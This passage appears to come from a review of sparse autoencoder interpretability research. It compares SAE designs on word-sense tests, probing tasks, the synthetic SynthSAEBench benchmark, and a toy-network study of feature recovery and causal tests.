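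Minegishi and colleagues collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as outer space and a gap between teeth. They checked whether the most active latent at that word was the same in both sentences. On GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though the newer designs usually have lower error at the same L0.

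That score doesn't reliably show whether an SAE separates meanings. The test counts a pair as a positive when the meaning is the same, so an SAE that used one latent per word regardless of meaning would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. An SAE that never confused two meanings but matched only half of the same-meaning pairs would also score 0.67. The default SAEs were also trained on sentences like the test's instead of general text, and the test considers only the most active latent. The result is evidence against ranking designs by squared error and L0 alone, but weak evidence that L1 training gives better features.

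*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the source of the more than 100 probing tasks in the L0 experiments above, compared classifiers built on SAE latents with simpler methods. According to *SynthSAEBench*, the SAEs did worse than supervised methods such as logistic regression on the original activations. If the latents matched the model's features closely, they should make concepts easier to detect, so this result counts against SAEs in general. It doesn't show whether the sparsity objective is at fault, because a concept that people have labelled may not be one of the model's features.

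### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* removes that uncertainty by generating activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The features differ in frequency, many are correlated, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature occurs only with a more general one. Each activation contains 34 features on average. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

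The benchmark scores the dictionary by pairing each latent with a different feature and averaging the overlaps between their directions. It scores the encoder by F1, treating each latent as a detector of the feature its direction matches best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also wrote this paper, in which they trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures, even though they explained relatively little of the variance. They are trained so that parts of the dictionary can reconstruct the input without the rest, which makes it more likely that general features keep their own latents. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored similarly on all three measures.

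Reducing the number of dimensions forced the features to overlap more. This lowered the explained variance of every design except matching pursuit, which explained more variance but recovered the features less well. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. This supports the earlier worry that a stronger encoder can reconstruct better without finding better features, at least for this method.

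The best SAEs had an F1 of only about 0.88, while logistic regression averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The comparison is unequal because the classifiers had labels and the SAEs didn't, but it shows that the gap Kantamneni and colleagues found can appear even when every feature is a linear direction and every label is correct.

The results are clearest as evidence against ranking designs only by reconstruction at a fixed L0. They don't show that L1 is the cause, since when the features varied more in strength, L1-trained SAEs had the best dictionary score of all, though not the best F1. They also don't show that every sparse code is bad, since Matryoshka SAEs have the same limit on L0 as BatchTopK SAEs. The benchmark doesn't include a language model, so it can't test whether downstream loss would have ranked the designs better. Its correlations and hierarchies are also guesses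 about what real models contain.

### From matching directions to causal tests

A dictionary score can be high even if the encoder doesn't activate the right latents. Bal tested both the dictionary and the encoder on a small network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represents 22 of the features and drops the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had an overlap of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign.

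| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

At an L0 of about 4, TopK had lower error than L1 and recovered more features, so the usual comparison of error at the same L0 picked the better dictionary. Across different values of L0, however, the SAEs with the lowest error recovered the fewest features. An L0 of 13 is far too high, because on average only 1.6 of the 32 features are present at once. An L0 that is too low also damages the dictionary.

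Bal then presented each feature alone and checked whether its matched latent was active. A second test set that latent to zero and measured the effect on the network's output, and a third switched the latent on when the feature was absent. In the first test, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) in the SAE with $k = 13$ were never active when their feature was present. The abstract gives the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but the 22 include every best match, however poor, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed.

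A repeat with stricter control of randomness gives a better estimate. With $k = 4$, all 22 features met the threshold and two had inactive latents. With $k = 13$, 18 met it and three had inactive latents. The SAE with $k = 13$ had recovered only 11% of features in the earlier runs, so the exact figures depend heavily on the training run.

All five latents were inactive for the same reason. The small network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions along the same line. If the test ignores sign, one latent can match both features in a pair, but a latent that can't go below zero is active for only one of them. A test that required the directions to agree in sign would have rejected all five matches. The problem therefore comes partly from the scoring and partly from the ban on negative values, which Zhu and colleagues also criticise. It would arise under either L1 or L0.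 Moving the activation backwards along the latent's direction still produced the missing feature, so a latent can be useless for detecting a feature and still work for steering.

A first trial on a real model was much less conclusive. Bal wrote eight positive and eight negative prompts for each of 83 concepts and estimated each concept's direction in GPT-2 small from the difference between their average activations. Even with the threshold for a match lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent in a published SAE, and one of those latents was inactive when its concept was present. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The SAE may have failed to separate these concepts, or the prompts may have given poor estimates of their directions.
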